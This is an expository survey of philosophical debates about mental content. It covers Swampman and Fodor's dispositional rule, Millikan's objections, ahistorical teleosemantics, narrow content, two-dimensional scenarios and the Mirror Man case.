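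Fodor's rule has an awkward result for people who do have a past. Suppose someone swaps Davidson and his twin overnight. The next morning Davidson looks at a glass of XYZ and thinks "this is water". The nearby situations now contain XYZ, so the rule seems to imply that he is right, although he has spent his life using the word for H2O. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* treats it as clear that newly swapped people still mean what they meant before.

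Swampman's thoughts about "my wife" raise a different difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he can't be right in thinking that he is going home to his wife, because she isn't his. "My" refers to whoever is thinking, so "my wife" refers to nobody. But if we apply Fodor's rule to the whole phrase, it refers to Davidson's wife, because she would cause Swampman to think "there's my wife". Fodor should presumably apply the rule only to simple thoughts, and let the content of a complex thought depend on its parts.

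Davidson can also think of his wife by name, and a name is simple. The rule therefore implies that Swampman can think about a woman he has never met. His belief that she lives in the house he is walking towards would be true, and his belief that he married her would be false. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* suggests that his names may instead be like "Dionysus", which refers to nobody but still let people have thoughts of a kind.

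### Which situations count?

Millikan denies that dispositions place any limits on what Swampman's thoughts are about. She is discussing "wide" dispositions, which connect a thinker to things in the surroundings, such as apples or a wife. (Narrow dispositions connect only stimulation of the body with brain states and movements.) Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The actual causes of Swampman's thoughts can't settle what they are about. He may never come across some of the things he thinks about, and the wrong things sometimes cause his thoughts.
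2. So the theory must also count situations that never arise.
3. It can't count every situation that the laws of nature allow, because then his actual surroundings would make no difference.
4. So it needs a principle that starts from his actual surroundings and selects some possible situations but not others.
5. There is no such principle that does not appeal to history.
6. So dispositions without history do not settle what his thoughts are about.

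The first premise is easy to accept. Swampman may never again encounter molybdenum or anything to do with it. He may see his "wife" in the garden and never find out that it was her sister Elise. He may even have a concept that he applies only once or twice in his life, wrongly each time.

Millikan focuses mostly on the fifth premise. Even if the theory is restricted to things that actually exist, which would exclude imaginary fruits designed to look like pears, it still needs a limit on how much those things may change. Swampman would not recognise Davidson's wife in a disguise meant to fool him, or apples if growers had replaced every variety with an oblong orange one.

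The theory must also say how far things may move. One of Davidson's friends may have a double in Australia, and a planet near Alpha Centauri may have fruit that looks just like apples. If the double moved to Berkeley, Swampman would take one person for the other. A defender could count only the places that Swampman has the transport to reach, but Millikan asks how much luck he is allowed in getting there and whether new inventions count.

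The theory's results also depend on what equipment Swampman is allowed. If he comes out of the swamp nearly blind, he should surely be allowed glasses, but Millikan asks whether he may also have a telescope, or an electron microscope and its manual. The answer affects what words like "elm" mean. Putnam would say "elm" in front of a beech, and beeches are nearby, so his word means *elm or beech* unless asking a botanist counts as one of his ways of detecting elms. If asking an expert counts, Fodor's rule could also distinguish Burge's two patients, whose doctors would correct them differently.

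The theory should exclude situations that would fool Swampman, such as a magicians' convention or a park full of mechanical rabbits. But it can't exclude them on the grounds that they would fool him, because a mechanical rabbit fools him only if his thought is about real rabbits, and the theory is supposed to explain why it is.

Millikan argues that if we reply that only normal conditions count, we must say what they are normal *for*. Human beings normally live on the ground, in air at about one atmosphere, with daylight for part of each day, but these conditions also hold at a magicians' convention, where people are easily fooled. The conditions in which people can recognise things depend on what each person has learned. Millikan can tell a beech from an elm at some distance, though Putnam can't, and she can tell a viola from a violin by sight, but not from thirty feet away. She thinks we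 can find the normal conditions for using a particular concept only by looking at how its owner acquired it, which we can't do for Swampman because he didn't acquire his concepts.

Some of these questions are less troubling than Millikan makes them sound. Swampman could not easily have encountered fruit near Alpha Centauri, and a theory of content can tolerate some vagueness about which possibilities are too remote to count. But setting aside remote possibilities doesn't exclude mistakes that could easily happen. If Elise lives down the road, she would cause the same thought in many situations that could easily arise, so Fodor's rule implies that the thought is about either sister.

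### Attempts at a principle

In 1990, Fodor published a proposal about mistaken thoughts called asymmetric dependence. A dog on a dark night may make someone think of a cat, but only because cats make that person think of cats. If cats stopped causing the thought, dogs on dark nights would stop too, but cats would still cause it if the dogs did not. On this account, the thought is therefore about cats.

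It is hard to see how this applies to Swampman and the sisters. Both women cause his thought because they match the same pattern in his brain, and Elise would still match it if Davidson's wife changed her appearance. Swampman might take back his thought after a closer look at Elise, but not after a closer look at Davidson's wife. This difference in his dispositions may be Fodor's best answer, but it assumes that close looks count for more than glances, and it fails if the sisters look too alike for him ever to tell them apart.

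Jesse Prinz later tried to improve on Fodor. *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (Artiga 2012) describes his view that a concept is about a kind of thing if things of that kind would cause the concept in all nearby situations where the thinker has it, and if one of them first caused it. Prinz wanted the first condition to allow Swampman to have thoughts. He added the second because, without it, the concept of water would also be about XYZ if XYZ could easily have filled the lakes. As Artiga points out, the second condition excludes Swampman again, because nothing of the right kind first caused his concepts.

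Artiga also shows that appealing to nearby situations can give the wrong result for ordinary people. John's sight was damaged in a very unlucky traffic accident when he was a child, and he has used a single concept for oranges and tangerines ever since. In nearby situations the accident never happened, and only oranges cause this concept. If an orange was also the first thing to cause it, Prinz's theory implies that the concept means *orange*, though it seems to cover both fruits. Fodor could avoid this by keeping John's brain as it is and varying only his surroundings. That restriction is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish Elise from her sister.

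Artiga has a more general worry, which also applies to asymmetric dependence. In nearby situations, monarch butterflies would cause someone to think of monarchs, but perhaps this is true because the thought is about monarchs. If so, the fact that they would cause the thought cannot explain what it is about. The Swampman case helps Fodor here. We can explain why Swampman would say "water" at the sight of water by the structure of his brain, without mentioning meaning, just as we can explain why a glass would break by the structure of the glass.

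So neither Fodor nor Prinz has a principle that deals with easy mistakes, and Millikan's challenge remains unanswered. It is less of a problem for a view that uses dispositions only where history doesn't settle the content. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* proposes that a speaker's past applications of a word count most, then firmly held beliefs, such as that water is a single natural kind, and then dispositions. This ranking gives Putnam's result for Oscar, who would apply "water" to XYZ but has only ever applied it to H2O and believes that it names one kind of stuff.

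Dispositions are still needed on this view, because past uses usually fit more than one meaning. Suppose everything magenta on Earth has a certain surface texture, and magenta things on another planet have a different one. Past uses of "magenta" fit both the colour and the texture. Visitors from Earth would readily call the new things magenta, and the word does seem to apply to them. Millikan's questions remain for Swampman, who has only his dispositions, but for everyone else past use has already ruled out most candidate meanings.

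### Functions without a past

Another way to give Swampman thoughts is to keep the teleosemantic idea that content comes from functions, but deny that functions come from history. Sebastián defends such a notion of function in *Functions and mental representation*, arguing that representation should not depend on natural selection. The best-known proposal is Bence Nanay's.

Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, objects that the historical account looks to what earlier hearts did, and so assumes that we can already say which earlier organs were hearts. We can't identify them by shape, since a malformed heart is still a heart, or by descent, since an eagle's wing descends from an amphibian's foreleg. If we identify them by their function of pumping blood, the account is circular. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied that we can trace an organ's line of descent and divide it where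 selection for pumping starts and stops, without first knowing the organ's function. This seems to avoid the circularity, though Nanay (2012), in *Function attribution depends on the explanatory context*, disagrees.

Nanay's alternative looks only at the particular organ and what it would do. Slightly simplified, it is:

*Doing F is a function of a trait if and only if some fairly close situation in which the trait does F and this adds to the organism's fitness is closer to the actual one than any in which the trait does F and this does not add to it.*

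Fitness means, roughly, success in passing on genes, including through relatives. If Swampman's heart pumped blood, this would add to his fitness, so pumping is its function. On this theory, Lalor's duplicate, who appears in the middle of a heart attack, has something wrong with its heart. The theory also allows the same body part to have different functions in different people. Nanay's foot could serve as a paddle, but paddling with it would not add to his fitness in the closest situations, so paddling isn't its function. Paddling may be a function of the feet of Michael Phelps, the Olympic swimmer.

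Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, argues that this definition gives traits too many functions. People might easily feed a nightingale because they enjoyed its song, so pleasing people becomes a function of the song. The definition also gives traits too few functions. If someone's retina and optic nerve are both damaged, then in the closest situation where the retina responds to light, the nerve still doesn't work, so the response doesn't help. The definition therefore implies that responding to light is not a function of the retina. It also can't distinguish a kiwi's wing, which has lost the function of flight, from a sparrow's malformed wing, which has that function but can't perform it.

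Nanay replies that the relevant situations depend on what we are trying to explain. An eye in a dark bedroom has a function if we are willing to consider the same room with the light on. Artiga asks whose explanatory interests matter. If anyone's interests count, a heart may have no function relative to some people's. If only scientists' interests count, the theory seems circular, since scientists are interested in certain effects because those effects are functions.

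This defence is even less useful in a theory of content. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay argues that a different notion of function and a narrower scope would make teleosemantics less problematic. But an explanatory interest is itself a state with content, so interests can't be part of the explanation of what content is. It is also hard to believe that whether Swampman is thinking about water depends on what somebody else wants to explain.

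*The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023) makes a similar criticism of every theory of this kind, including Schroeder's. Because these theories rely on dispositions, either they make content depend too much on a creature's present circumstances or they must use history to specify which circumstances matter. This is very close to Millikan's argument against Fodor, since a theory that applies dispositions to functions rather than thoughts must still specify which situations count.

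### Is the disagreement only about words?

Fodor, Davidson and Millikan differ most clearly over the first moment of a duplicate's existence:

| Speaker | What "water" means for Fodor | For Davidson | For Millikan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman in his first minute on Earth | Water | Nothing | Nothing |
| Swampman in his first minute on Twin Earth | XYZ | Nothing | Nothing |
| Swampman after ten years on Earth | Water | Water | Nothing |
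| Davidson on the morning after an unnoticed swap | XYZ | Water | Water |

No experiment could decide between the two sides, because they agree about everything that happens in Swampman's brain and every movement he makes. Their disagreement may therefore be only about what the word "thought" means.

Millikan takes this suspicion seriously, and compares it with a story of William James's. Some campers walk around a tree with a squirrel on its trunk, and the squirrel keeps moving so that its belly always faces them. They have gone around the squirrel in the sense of being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not in the sense of being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once these senses are distinguished, the dispute ends. Similarly, a man who thinks about his wife normally has human ancestors, a past that includes her, a brain with a certain structure, and dispositions that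 connect him to her. Perhaps Swampman has only some of these features, and we can decide whether to call the result a thought.

But unlike the campers, Fodor and Millikan disagree about the facts. Fodor believes that Swampman's dispositions single out water, while Millikan believes they single out nothing without a history. If she is right, Swampman lacks something that Fodor thought he had, whatever we decide to call it.

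Brook and Stainton leave open whether the causal rule and Fodor's rule are rival theories of content or describe two kinds of content. The case of the swapped Davidson is a reason to treat them as rivals. Everyone agrees that he has thoughts, and when he looks at a glass of XYZ and thinks "this is water", he is either right or wrong. Anyone who says that he is right in one sense and wrong in another would have to explain which sense matters when we ask whether he has made a mistake.

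Whether Swampman has thoughts in his first minute may also matter in practice. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* observes that it would be very hard to deny that he is responsible for his actions on the ground that he is not yet a thinking creature. If he hit someone as he left the swamp, Davidson's view would imply that he did not mean to, and the victim would probably not consider the question of whether he meant to merely verbal.

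## Narrow content: what duplicates are said to share

Suppose Oscar and his twin are both thirsty. Each says "I'd like some water", walks to the kitchen and turns on the tap. If someone had swapped them overnight, they would have made the same movements in each other's kitchens. According to externalists, Oscar wants water and his twin wants twater, but this difference doesn't seem to help explain why either man went to the kitchen. The same state seems to explain both walks, which suggests that a science of behaviour should study that state.

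Many defenders of narrow content accept Putnam's and Burge's verdicts and agree that ordinary beliefs have wide content, but claim that these beliefs also have a second content, which duplicates share. Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reject the verdicts and think that ordinary belief content is already narrow.

### Explaining what duplicates do

The principle of psychological autonomy, as Stich (2011) calls it in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, requires that anything psychologists use to explain behaviour supervene on a person's current, internal, physical state. Stich believes that Eisenhower played golf. A duplicate of Stich in a far corner of the universe has a matching belief about some other statesman, which could be false even if Stich's is true. The ordinary contents of their beliefs therefore differ, so the principle excludes such contents from psychology. Stich concluded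 that psychologists should do without beliefs and desires as we ordinarily understand them. Defenders of narrow content want to accept the principle and keep the beliefs, so they need a content that duplicates share.

Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, discusses an example of Brian Loar's that makes the principle attractive. In it, we find a diary from either Earth or Twin Earth with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We can explain why the diarist stayed on the beach by saying she thought that the water was rough and that people shouldn't swim in rough water. Finding out which planet she lived on wouldn't improve this explanation. If we had to give different explanations for diarists on Earth and Twin Earth, we would miss what they have in common.

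Narrow content may also help explain why some people with contradictory beliefs are still rational. In a puzzle of Saul Kripke's, Pierre grows up in France and believes what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English without translating it, and comes to believe that London is not pretty. He never realises that Londres is London. In terms of wide content, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, yet he has reasoned well and could not discover the contradiction by thinking. If the narrow contents of his two beliefs don't conflict, that would explain how he can hold both and still be rational.

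These examples make a good case that duplicates share something that explains how they act and reason, but they don't yet show that it is a kind of content. Wide content also seems better at explaining what people do over a longer period, as Timothy Williamson has argued. If Oscar sets out to visit his brother, we can predict that he will end up at his brother's house and his twin at a different man's, even if Oscar's brother has just moved and Oscar has to ask for directions.

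### Fodor's argument from causal powers

In 1987 Fodor argued that the goals of science in general require narrow content. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour in virtue of their content.
2. What a state can cause depends only on how things are inside the thinker, so the states of duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Duplicates can differ in wide content.
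4. So wide content is not what gives beliefs and desires their power to cause behaviour.
5. So they must also have a narrow content, which does.

The second premise has some intuitive support. Surroundings can affect what people do only by affecting their bodies. We also compare people's powers by imagining them in the same circumstances. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an astronaut who lifts a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon isn't stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth.

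Fodor illustrated the premise with a coin. Suppose every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle while his coin is heads up and a T-particle while it is tails up. Turning the coin over changes every particle from one kind to the other but doesn't change what the particles can do, so it would be a mistake for a physicist to classify them this way. Fodor thought a psychologist who put Oscar's desire and his twin's into different categories would be making a similar mistake.

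One objection is that the desires have different effects, since Oscar asks for water and his twin asks for twater. Fodor replied that the twins' brain states also cause these requests, so by the same reasoning their brain states would belong to different types, which is absurd when the brains are identical.

Egan answers with two physically identical answering machines. One, designed for single people, plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines make the same sounds but give different messages, and nobody would conclude that they differ inside. So actions can differ in kind even when the brain states behind them do not. Egan adds that this doesn't help the externalist either, because the twins' surroundings might explain why their requests differ even if their desires are the same.

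Fodor also thought that a liquid could not change someone's mind without changing the brain, unless it acted mysteriously at a distance. Burge and Egan reply that the liquid affects how we should classify the twins' mental states but doesn't cause the difference between them. Geologists use a rock's origin to decide whether it is igneous or sedimentary. If animals evolved today that matched the extinct pterodactyl in everything but ancestry, biologists would count them as a new species. Burge also imagined an organ just like a heart except that its function is to pump waste. Even if a surgeon could replace either organ with the other, a biologist would have good reason to distinguish them.

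So Fodor's second premise is not a general rule of science. He weakened it in 1991, allowing that a relation such as being a planet can affect what a thing does, and looked for a test that would admit planets but exclude coins and wide content. Egan's simpler diagnosis of the coin example is that dividing particles into H-particles and T-particles explains nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already explain. If Egan is right, we can find out whether psychologists should distinguish wanting water from wanting twater only by looking at what they need to explain.

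### Marr's theory of vision

Burge made this kind of argument in 1986, using David Marr's theory of how people see shapes. In this theory, the visual system derives three-dimensional shapes in stages, starting from flat images on the retina. An early stage, the *primal sketch*, records changes in brightness across the image. A later stage, the *2.5-D sketch*, records how far away the visible surfaces are and which way they face.

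Many different scenes could produce the same flat image, so the visual system can't determine what is there from the image alone. Marr proposed that it also relies on built-in assumptions that usually hold in our world. One is that if a set of moving points could belong to a single rigid object, it does. Shimon Ullman proved that three suitable views of four non-coplanar points on a rigid object are enough to determine the object's three-dimensional structure. The assumption works well because most things around us are rigid, but it would often mislead people in a world where everything was made of jelly.

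Burge's argument can be condensed as follows:

1. Marr's theory classifies visual states by what they represent.
2. What they represent depends on what normally causes them in the perceiver's surroundings.
3. If the objects or the laws of optics were different, something else could normally cause the same physical states in the same eyes and nerves.
4. So two people with the same internal physical history could have visual states that represent different things.
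5. So Marr's theory can classify the visual states of duplicates differently.

For example, thin shadows might normally cause a certain state in people here, while thin cracks normally cause it in their duplicates elsewhere.

Egan disputes the first premise. The elements of the primal sketch, such as blobs and the ends of lines, are features of the image rather than of the objects in front of the viewer. Marr often describes later states by what they represent in the world, but Egan thinks these descriptions may only serve to make the theory intelligible, as familiar notions helped Niels Bohr present his theory of the atom. If we moved someone to a world where her visual states represented different things, Marr's theory would still be true of her. Her visual system would perform the same calculations in the same way, and only our description of what they were for would change.

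Egan seems right about the calculations. But Egan also thinks that a theory of vision should help explain how seeing contributes to people's success in their surroundings, and that Marr's descriptions do this. If a good theory must do this, the descriptions are hard to dismiss as mere presentation. Egan concludes, more cautiously than either side, that a theory of the mechanisms behind an ability will probably classify duplicates together, while a theory of how people behave in a particular environment probably won't.

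If Egan is right about Marr, duplicates would share a calculation, but this doesn't establish that they share narrow *content*, because the calculation might have no content until we relate it to some surroundings. According to *Content Computation and Externalism*, most philosophers think that computational theories distinguish mental representations only by their syntax (roughly, their form), not by what they represent. Segal proposed instead that Marr's states have narrow contents. Egan objects that such a content would have to list every possible normal cause of the state, such as a shadow, a crack or a hair on a lens, and that the list would explain nothing that the calculation doesn't.

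### "I", "here" and "water"

A defender of narrow content therefore needs to say what the shared content is. Fodor's account is easiest to understand through words like "I". Suppose Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices, Varnsen in room 250 and his duplicate in room 251, and each thinks "I am in room 250." Only Varnsen is right. Any internalist has to accept that the two men are thinking about different people.

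They do share a rule, however. "I" refers to whoever is thinking it, "here" to the place where they are, and "now" to the time. Each rule is a function, in the mathematical sense, from contexts to the things that the word refers to. Fodor proposed that the narrow content of *any* thought is a function of this kind, from contexts to wide contents. For the thought that Oscar and his twin both express as "water quenches thirst", the function gives:

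*f*(a thinker who acquired the word on Earth) = that water quenches thirst

*f*(a thinker who acquired the word on Twin Earth) = that twater quenches thirst

The twins share *f* but believe different things because their contexts differ. Burge's patient likewise has a single function, which gives a belief about arthritis in one community and a belief about tharthritis in the other.

Fodor can accept Burge's point that "water", unlike "here", doesn't change its reference whenever the speaker moves, as long as the context includes where the thinker acquired a word as well as where the thinker is now. Stephen White drew this distinction in 1982. Swampman would share Davidson's functions, but, oddly, they would give him no wide content, because they depend on where a word was acquired and he never acquired his words anywhere.

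Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that Fodor's functions are not contents, because they have no truth conditions. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and the twins both think "Lake Superior is full of water." The twin's thought is true and Oscar's is false, but the function they share is neither true nor false until we add a context. Stalnaker concluded that Fodor's narrow content is just syntax. The objection seems right, and the example of "I" supports it. Varnsen and his duplicate share a rule for "I", but neither is thinking about the rule, and the rule alone doesn't represent anybody as in room 250. Fodor came close to accepting the objection in a passage that Stich quotes, where he described his view as "a 'no content' account of narrow content".

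Narrow content on this view also seems impossible to put into words, since any English sentence stating it would have a wide content. Stich and Valerie Walker proposed a notation to get round this. A state has the narrow content [water is wet] if it has the wide content that water is wet, or if a physically identical state in one of the thinker's duplicates has that wide content. But then everyone who believes that water is wet shares a narrow content. A chemist and a child may both believe it while thinking about water very differently, and narrow content was supposed to capture such differences. By the time Fodor published *The Elm and the Expert*, he no longer thought that psychology needed narrow content.

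### Scenarios

David Lewis, Frank Jackson and David Chalmers have defended an account on which the shared content can be true or false. Chalmers, in *Narrow Content*, his 2018 review of a book with the same title, calls the account two-dimensional because it gives a thought one content that depends on the environment and another that does not. The second content assigns truth values to scenarios. A scenario is a complete way the world might be, with one person and one time marked to show where the thinker is. To find out whether a thought is true in a scenario, we suppose that the scenario is how things actually are.

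Suppose that Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water", and that his twin has the corresponding thought.

| Scenario | The content they share | Oscar's wide content | His twin's wide content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thinker grew up with H2O, and the beaker holds H2O | True | True | False |
| The thinker grew up with XYZ, and the beaker holds XYZ | True | False | True |
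| The thinker grew up with H2O, and the beaker holds XYZ | False | False | True |
| The thinker grew up with H2O, and the beaker holds sulphuric acid | False | False | False |

Oscar's wide content is true when the beaker holds H2O, and his twin's is true when it holds XYZ. The shared content is true when the beaker holds the liquid the thinker has been calling "water". The third row shows that this content differs from "H2O or XYZ".

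This account distinguishes two questions. The first is what we would conclude if we learned that our lakes have always contained XYZ. We would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. The second is whether, given that the lakes actually contain H2O, they would have contained water if XYZ had filled them instead, and the answer is no. The shared content depends on answers to the first kind of question, and wide content on answers to the second.

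One way to fill in the shared column is to work out the thought's wide content in each scenario and check whether that content is true there. Block and Stalnaker pointed out that we would first need to know which thoughts in other scenarios count as the same thought. If the same vehicle is enough, we have to include a scenario in which that pattern of brain activity means that dogs have fur. If the thought must keep its wide content, we have to leave out Twin Earth. If it must keep its narrow content, the procedure is circular.

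Chalmers avoids this by asking what the thinker could work out by reasoning alone from a full description of the scenario. For example, if the liquid in the lakes is XYZ, and the beaker holds XYZ, does the beaker contain water? This method doesn't start from wide content, and it works even for scenarios in which nobody is having the thought. But it needs a description, so it faces a problem that Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer, among others, raised against simpler accounts. A description such as "the clear, drinkable liquid around here" contains words that are open to the same thought experiments. Oscar could have a duplicate in a community that uses "liquid" for very fine powders. If we replace "liquid" with a further description, the words in that description may have the same problem.

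Chalmers requires scenarios to be described using only neutral terms, which exclude most names, words for natural kinds and words that speakers use with deference to others. The thinker may still use "I" and "now" to mark a place in the scenario. Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer have questioned whether the remaining language is rich enough to describe the scenarios. An internalist could fairly answer that a content may exist even if we have no words for it. But Chalmers's method uses the description to determine which scenarios belong to the content, so his account needs more than the possibility that such contents exist.

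The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree. No surface is perfectly flat, but it is still useful to say that one is flatter than another. Similarly, "the clear liquid that people call 'water' is wet" is narrower than "water is wet", because more of Oscar's duplicates believe it. Degrees of narrowness may be all a psychologist needs, but they aren't enough for an internalist who claims that *every* possible duplicate shares a content.

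### Dry Earth

The two-dimensional account handles Boghossian's Dry Earth well. On Dry Earth, our duplicates only seem to have a liquid in their taps. Suppose one of them thinks that there is water in a glass. This thought has a truth condition in the sense used in the table. It is true only if the glass contains the liquid that the thinker has been calling "water". No such liquid exists, so the thought is false.

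The man on Dry Earth is harder for an externalist to explain. If he has no thought at all, it is unclear why he walked to the kitchen, though Oscar's walk had a good explanation. If "water" on Dry Earth is short for a description, such as "the clear liquid that comes out of taps", then the word stands for a complicated concept for him and a simple one for Oscar, even though they reason with it in exactly the same way.

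Segal argues similarly from ordinary concepts, such as witch, ghost and phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning things released). People have reasoned with these concepts and acted on them, although nothing in their surroundings could have supplied the content. Segal suspects that our concepts of real kinds guide us in the same way, and would do so even if the kinds did not exist.

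Daniel Korman and James Pryor replied on behalf of externalism in 2006 and 2007. An externalist can deny that thoughts about water require water. Macdonald (1998) notes in *Externalism and Norms* that no externalist of this kind seems to have held such a strong view, and Burge argued against it. An externalist can also accept that "water" is descriptive on Dry Earth. If our lakes had turned out to contain a huge number of different substances, we would probably have used "water" for anything with the right appearance. Perhaps the word works that way on Dry Earth too, because there is no common substance it could apply to. It is surprising that the contents of the lakes could affect whether a concept is simple, but externalists already accept that those contents affect what the concept is *of*.

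Dry Earth strengthens the case that duplicates share something, since the same explanation seems to fit a man with water in his glass and a man with nothing in it. But it doesn't refute externalism.

### Content from conscious experience

Some internalists try to base the shared content on what duplicates consciously experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for this in 2002:

1. Some content depends only on what a person's conscious experience is like.
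2. What the experience is like depends only on what is inside the person.
3. So some content depends only on what is inside the person.

They and George Graham support both premises with a thought experiment about a brain in a vat. Alien beings build an exact copy of someone's brain and connect it to a computer, whose inputs keep the two brains alike for a long time. The brain in the vat plausibly has the same experiences as the original. If it seems to the original that a glass of clear liquid is on a table, it seems so to the brain in the vat too. This experience already has content, because it represents things as being a certain way, and in the vat that content is false.

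This is a good argument about perception. To extend it to beliefs, its defenders need the bolder claim that thinking also has a distinctive feel, and that this feel determines what the thought is about. It is hard to see how a feeling could distinguish the belief that arthritis is painful from the belief that tharthritis is painful.

The second premise is also controversial. Dretske, who denied that Swampman feels anything, rejected it. Fisher (2007) also rejects it in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, using an example that doesn't depend on a lightning strike. Paula lives on Pulse World, where radiation from a nearby star hits everyone a hundred times a second. Brains there evolved to work with the pulses, which would drive a human mad. Paula is driving a car and enjoying the wind in her tentacles. On Earth, Edna is playing the saxophone and worrying that it will squeak. For a moment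 between pulses, everything in their heads is exactly alike. Fisher argues that they still have very different experiences, so experience can't depend only on what is in the head at that moment.

If Fisher's description is right, it refutes the view that a single instant of brain activity fixes an experience. It is a weaker objection to Horgan and Tienson, because the two brains in the vat example match over a substantial period. An internalist could say that hearing a saxophone takes longer than the hundredth of a second between pulses. Edna and Paula also have very different bodies, so they are not internal duplicates if "internal" means everything inside the skin.

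### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's book *Narrow Content* (2018) challenges all these accounts. In *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) summarise its thesis as saying that every version of internalism is false or "pointless".

In *Précis of narrow content*, a summary of their own work, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) admit that narrow contents are easy to come by. If we assigned the same content to every possible thought, duplicates would trivially share their contents. The interesting question is whether a narrow content can also be useful. At a minimum, it should determine whether a thought is true, given the circumstances in which the thought occurs.

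They then ask which circumstances a narrow content would need. A possible world is not enough, because Varnsen and his duplicate are in the same world and only one of them is right about his room. Adding the thinker solves this case but not that of Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats exactly, so the same thought may be true the first time and false the next. Adding the time gives a world, a person and a time, which together make up a scenario.

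Mirror Man is a counterexample to this too. The two halves of his brain are mirror images of each other. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on his left, and a wax model that looks exactly like Fine stands on his right. Mirror Man uses one half of his brain to think "Kit is human" about the figure on his left, and the other half to think the matching thought about the figure on his right. The two thoughts have the same internal features and relations, so any narrow content they have must be the same. They also have the same thinker, time and world, yet only the thought about Fine is true.

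Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, calls the case a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists, who have tried several replies. Chalmers considers the reply that the left and right halves differ, as left and right gloves do, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne could use a brain with a different kind of symmetry. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that the two halves are in effect two thinkers, but this doesn't cover further examples in the book. Jerzak suggests assigning contents to a thinker's whole view of the world instead of to separate thoughts. Byrne also prefers this approach but thinks it makes things worse for internalism. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none refutes internalism.

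Another option is to include the thought itself among the circumstances, so that Mirror Man's two thoughts have different circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object that we could then give every thought the same content and attribute all differences in truth to the circumstances, so the content would explain nothing.

Chalmers accepts that the argument works against the usual kind of scenario, but denies that it supports externalism. He imagines Mirror Man in a perfectly symmetrical galaxy with a human Kit on each side. Someone outside the galaxy is watching one of the Kits, and Mirror Man thinks of each, "Kit is being observed." By the same reasoning, the contents of his thoughts would depend on more than what his galaxy is like. But the thoughts differ because they are about two different people, however alike, and both people are inside the galaxy. It would therefore be wrong to infer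 that something outside the galaxy fixes the contents.

Chalmers therefore proposes contents that involve the thinker's own experiences or thoughts. One of Mirror Man's thoughts might have a content like "the cause of *this* experience is human", and the other might have the same form but involve a different experience. Nothing outside Mirror Man is needed to distinguish them. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such contents quasi-narrow, and object that they create a problem for thoughts like "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular", which anyone can know to be true without investigation. If each use of the name involves a different mental item, the two halves of the thought have different contents, and it is no longer obvious that both are true or both are false. Chalmers replies that both uses belong to one mental word, whereas Mirror Man has two mental words that happen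 to look alike.

This reply is promising, but it gives up the claim that duplicates share all their narrow contents. Oscar and his twin would differ, because each one's contents would involve his own experiences. This concession is smaller than it sounds, since the internalist already had to make an exception for "I". The twins' contents would still have the same form, and they wouldn't depend on the liquid in the lakes or on how other people talk.

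### Which side of the line?

Quasi-narrow contents also illustrate Brie Gertler's complaint that no way of separating internal from external properties classifies the familiar views correctly. Chalmers's view makes content independent of everything outside the thinker, but it isn't internalist on the usual definition. If we instead define internalism by that independence, we have to say what counts as part of the thinker, since Edna and Paula are alike inside the skull but differ elsewhere in their bodies.

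Katalin Farkas and Timothy Williamson have suggested defining internal states as conscious states that don't depend on the environment, which accommodates Descartes's view of the mind. But if Dretske is right that all experience depends on ancestry, no states are internal in this sense.

Gertler recommends replacing the dispute with better-defined questions. The thought experiments suggest some, such as whether changing only the liquid in the lakes, or only what doctors mean by "arthritis", could change what someone believes. Neither question requires a general theory of what is internal, since lakes and other people's use of words are outside the thinker wherever we draw the line.

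## Whether judgements about imaginary duplicates are evidence

No experiment can change the liquid in the lakes and leave the people as they were, so philosophers describe the case and judge what the people in it would believe. Externalists rely on the judgement that Oscar's twin has no beliefs about water. Critics of Davidson and Millikan rely on the judgement that Swampman, who seems to chat with Davidson's friends, must believe something. Teleosemanticists usually accept the first judgement and reject the second, while internalists do the reverse. Both need a reason to trust our judgement about one imaginary duplicate but not the other.

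The judgement about Swampman has been very influential. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who want to explain the mind in scientific terms. Swampman was their most important reason for not accepting teleosemantics, the view that content depends on functions, which in turn depend on history.

### The comparison with water

Millikan, Neander and Papineau reply that this judgement is not the right kind of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their defence by a comparison with water, which goes roughly like this:

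1. Teleosemantics is a theory of what content really is in the creatures that exist, as chemistry is a theory of what water really is.
2. A theory of this kind can be right even if people would misclassify a lookalike. XYZ would not be water, although everyone who came across it might call it water.
3. Swampman is a lookalike of a thinker.
4. So the judgement that he has thoughts does not show that teleosemantics is false.

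The defence allows that Swampman could exist. If he appeared tomorrow, he would still have no thoughts, just as XYZ would still not be water if astronauts found some. Papineau wrote that imaginary Swampmen are "no more relevant to teleosemantics than imaginary molecular make-ups are relevant to chemistry" (quoted in Peters 2014, *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*).

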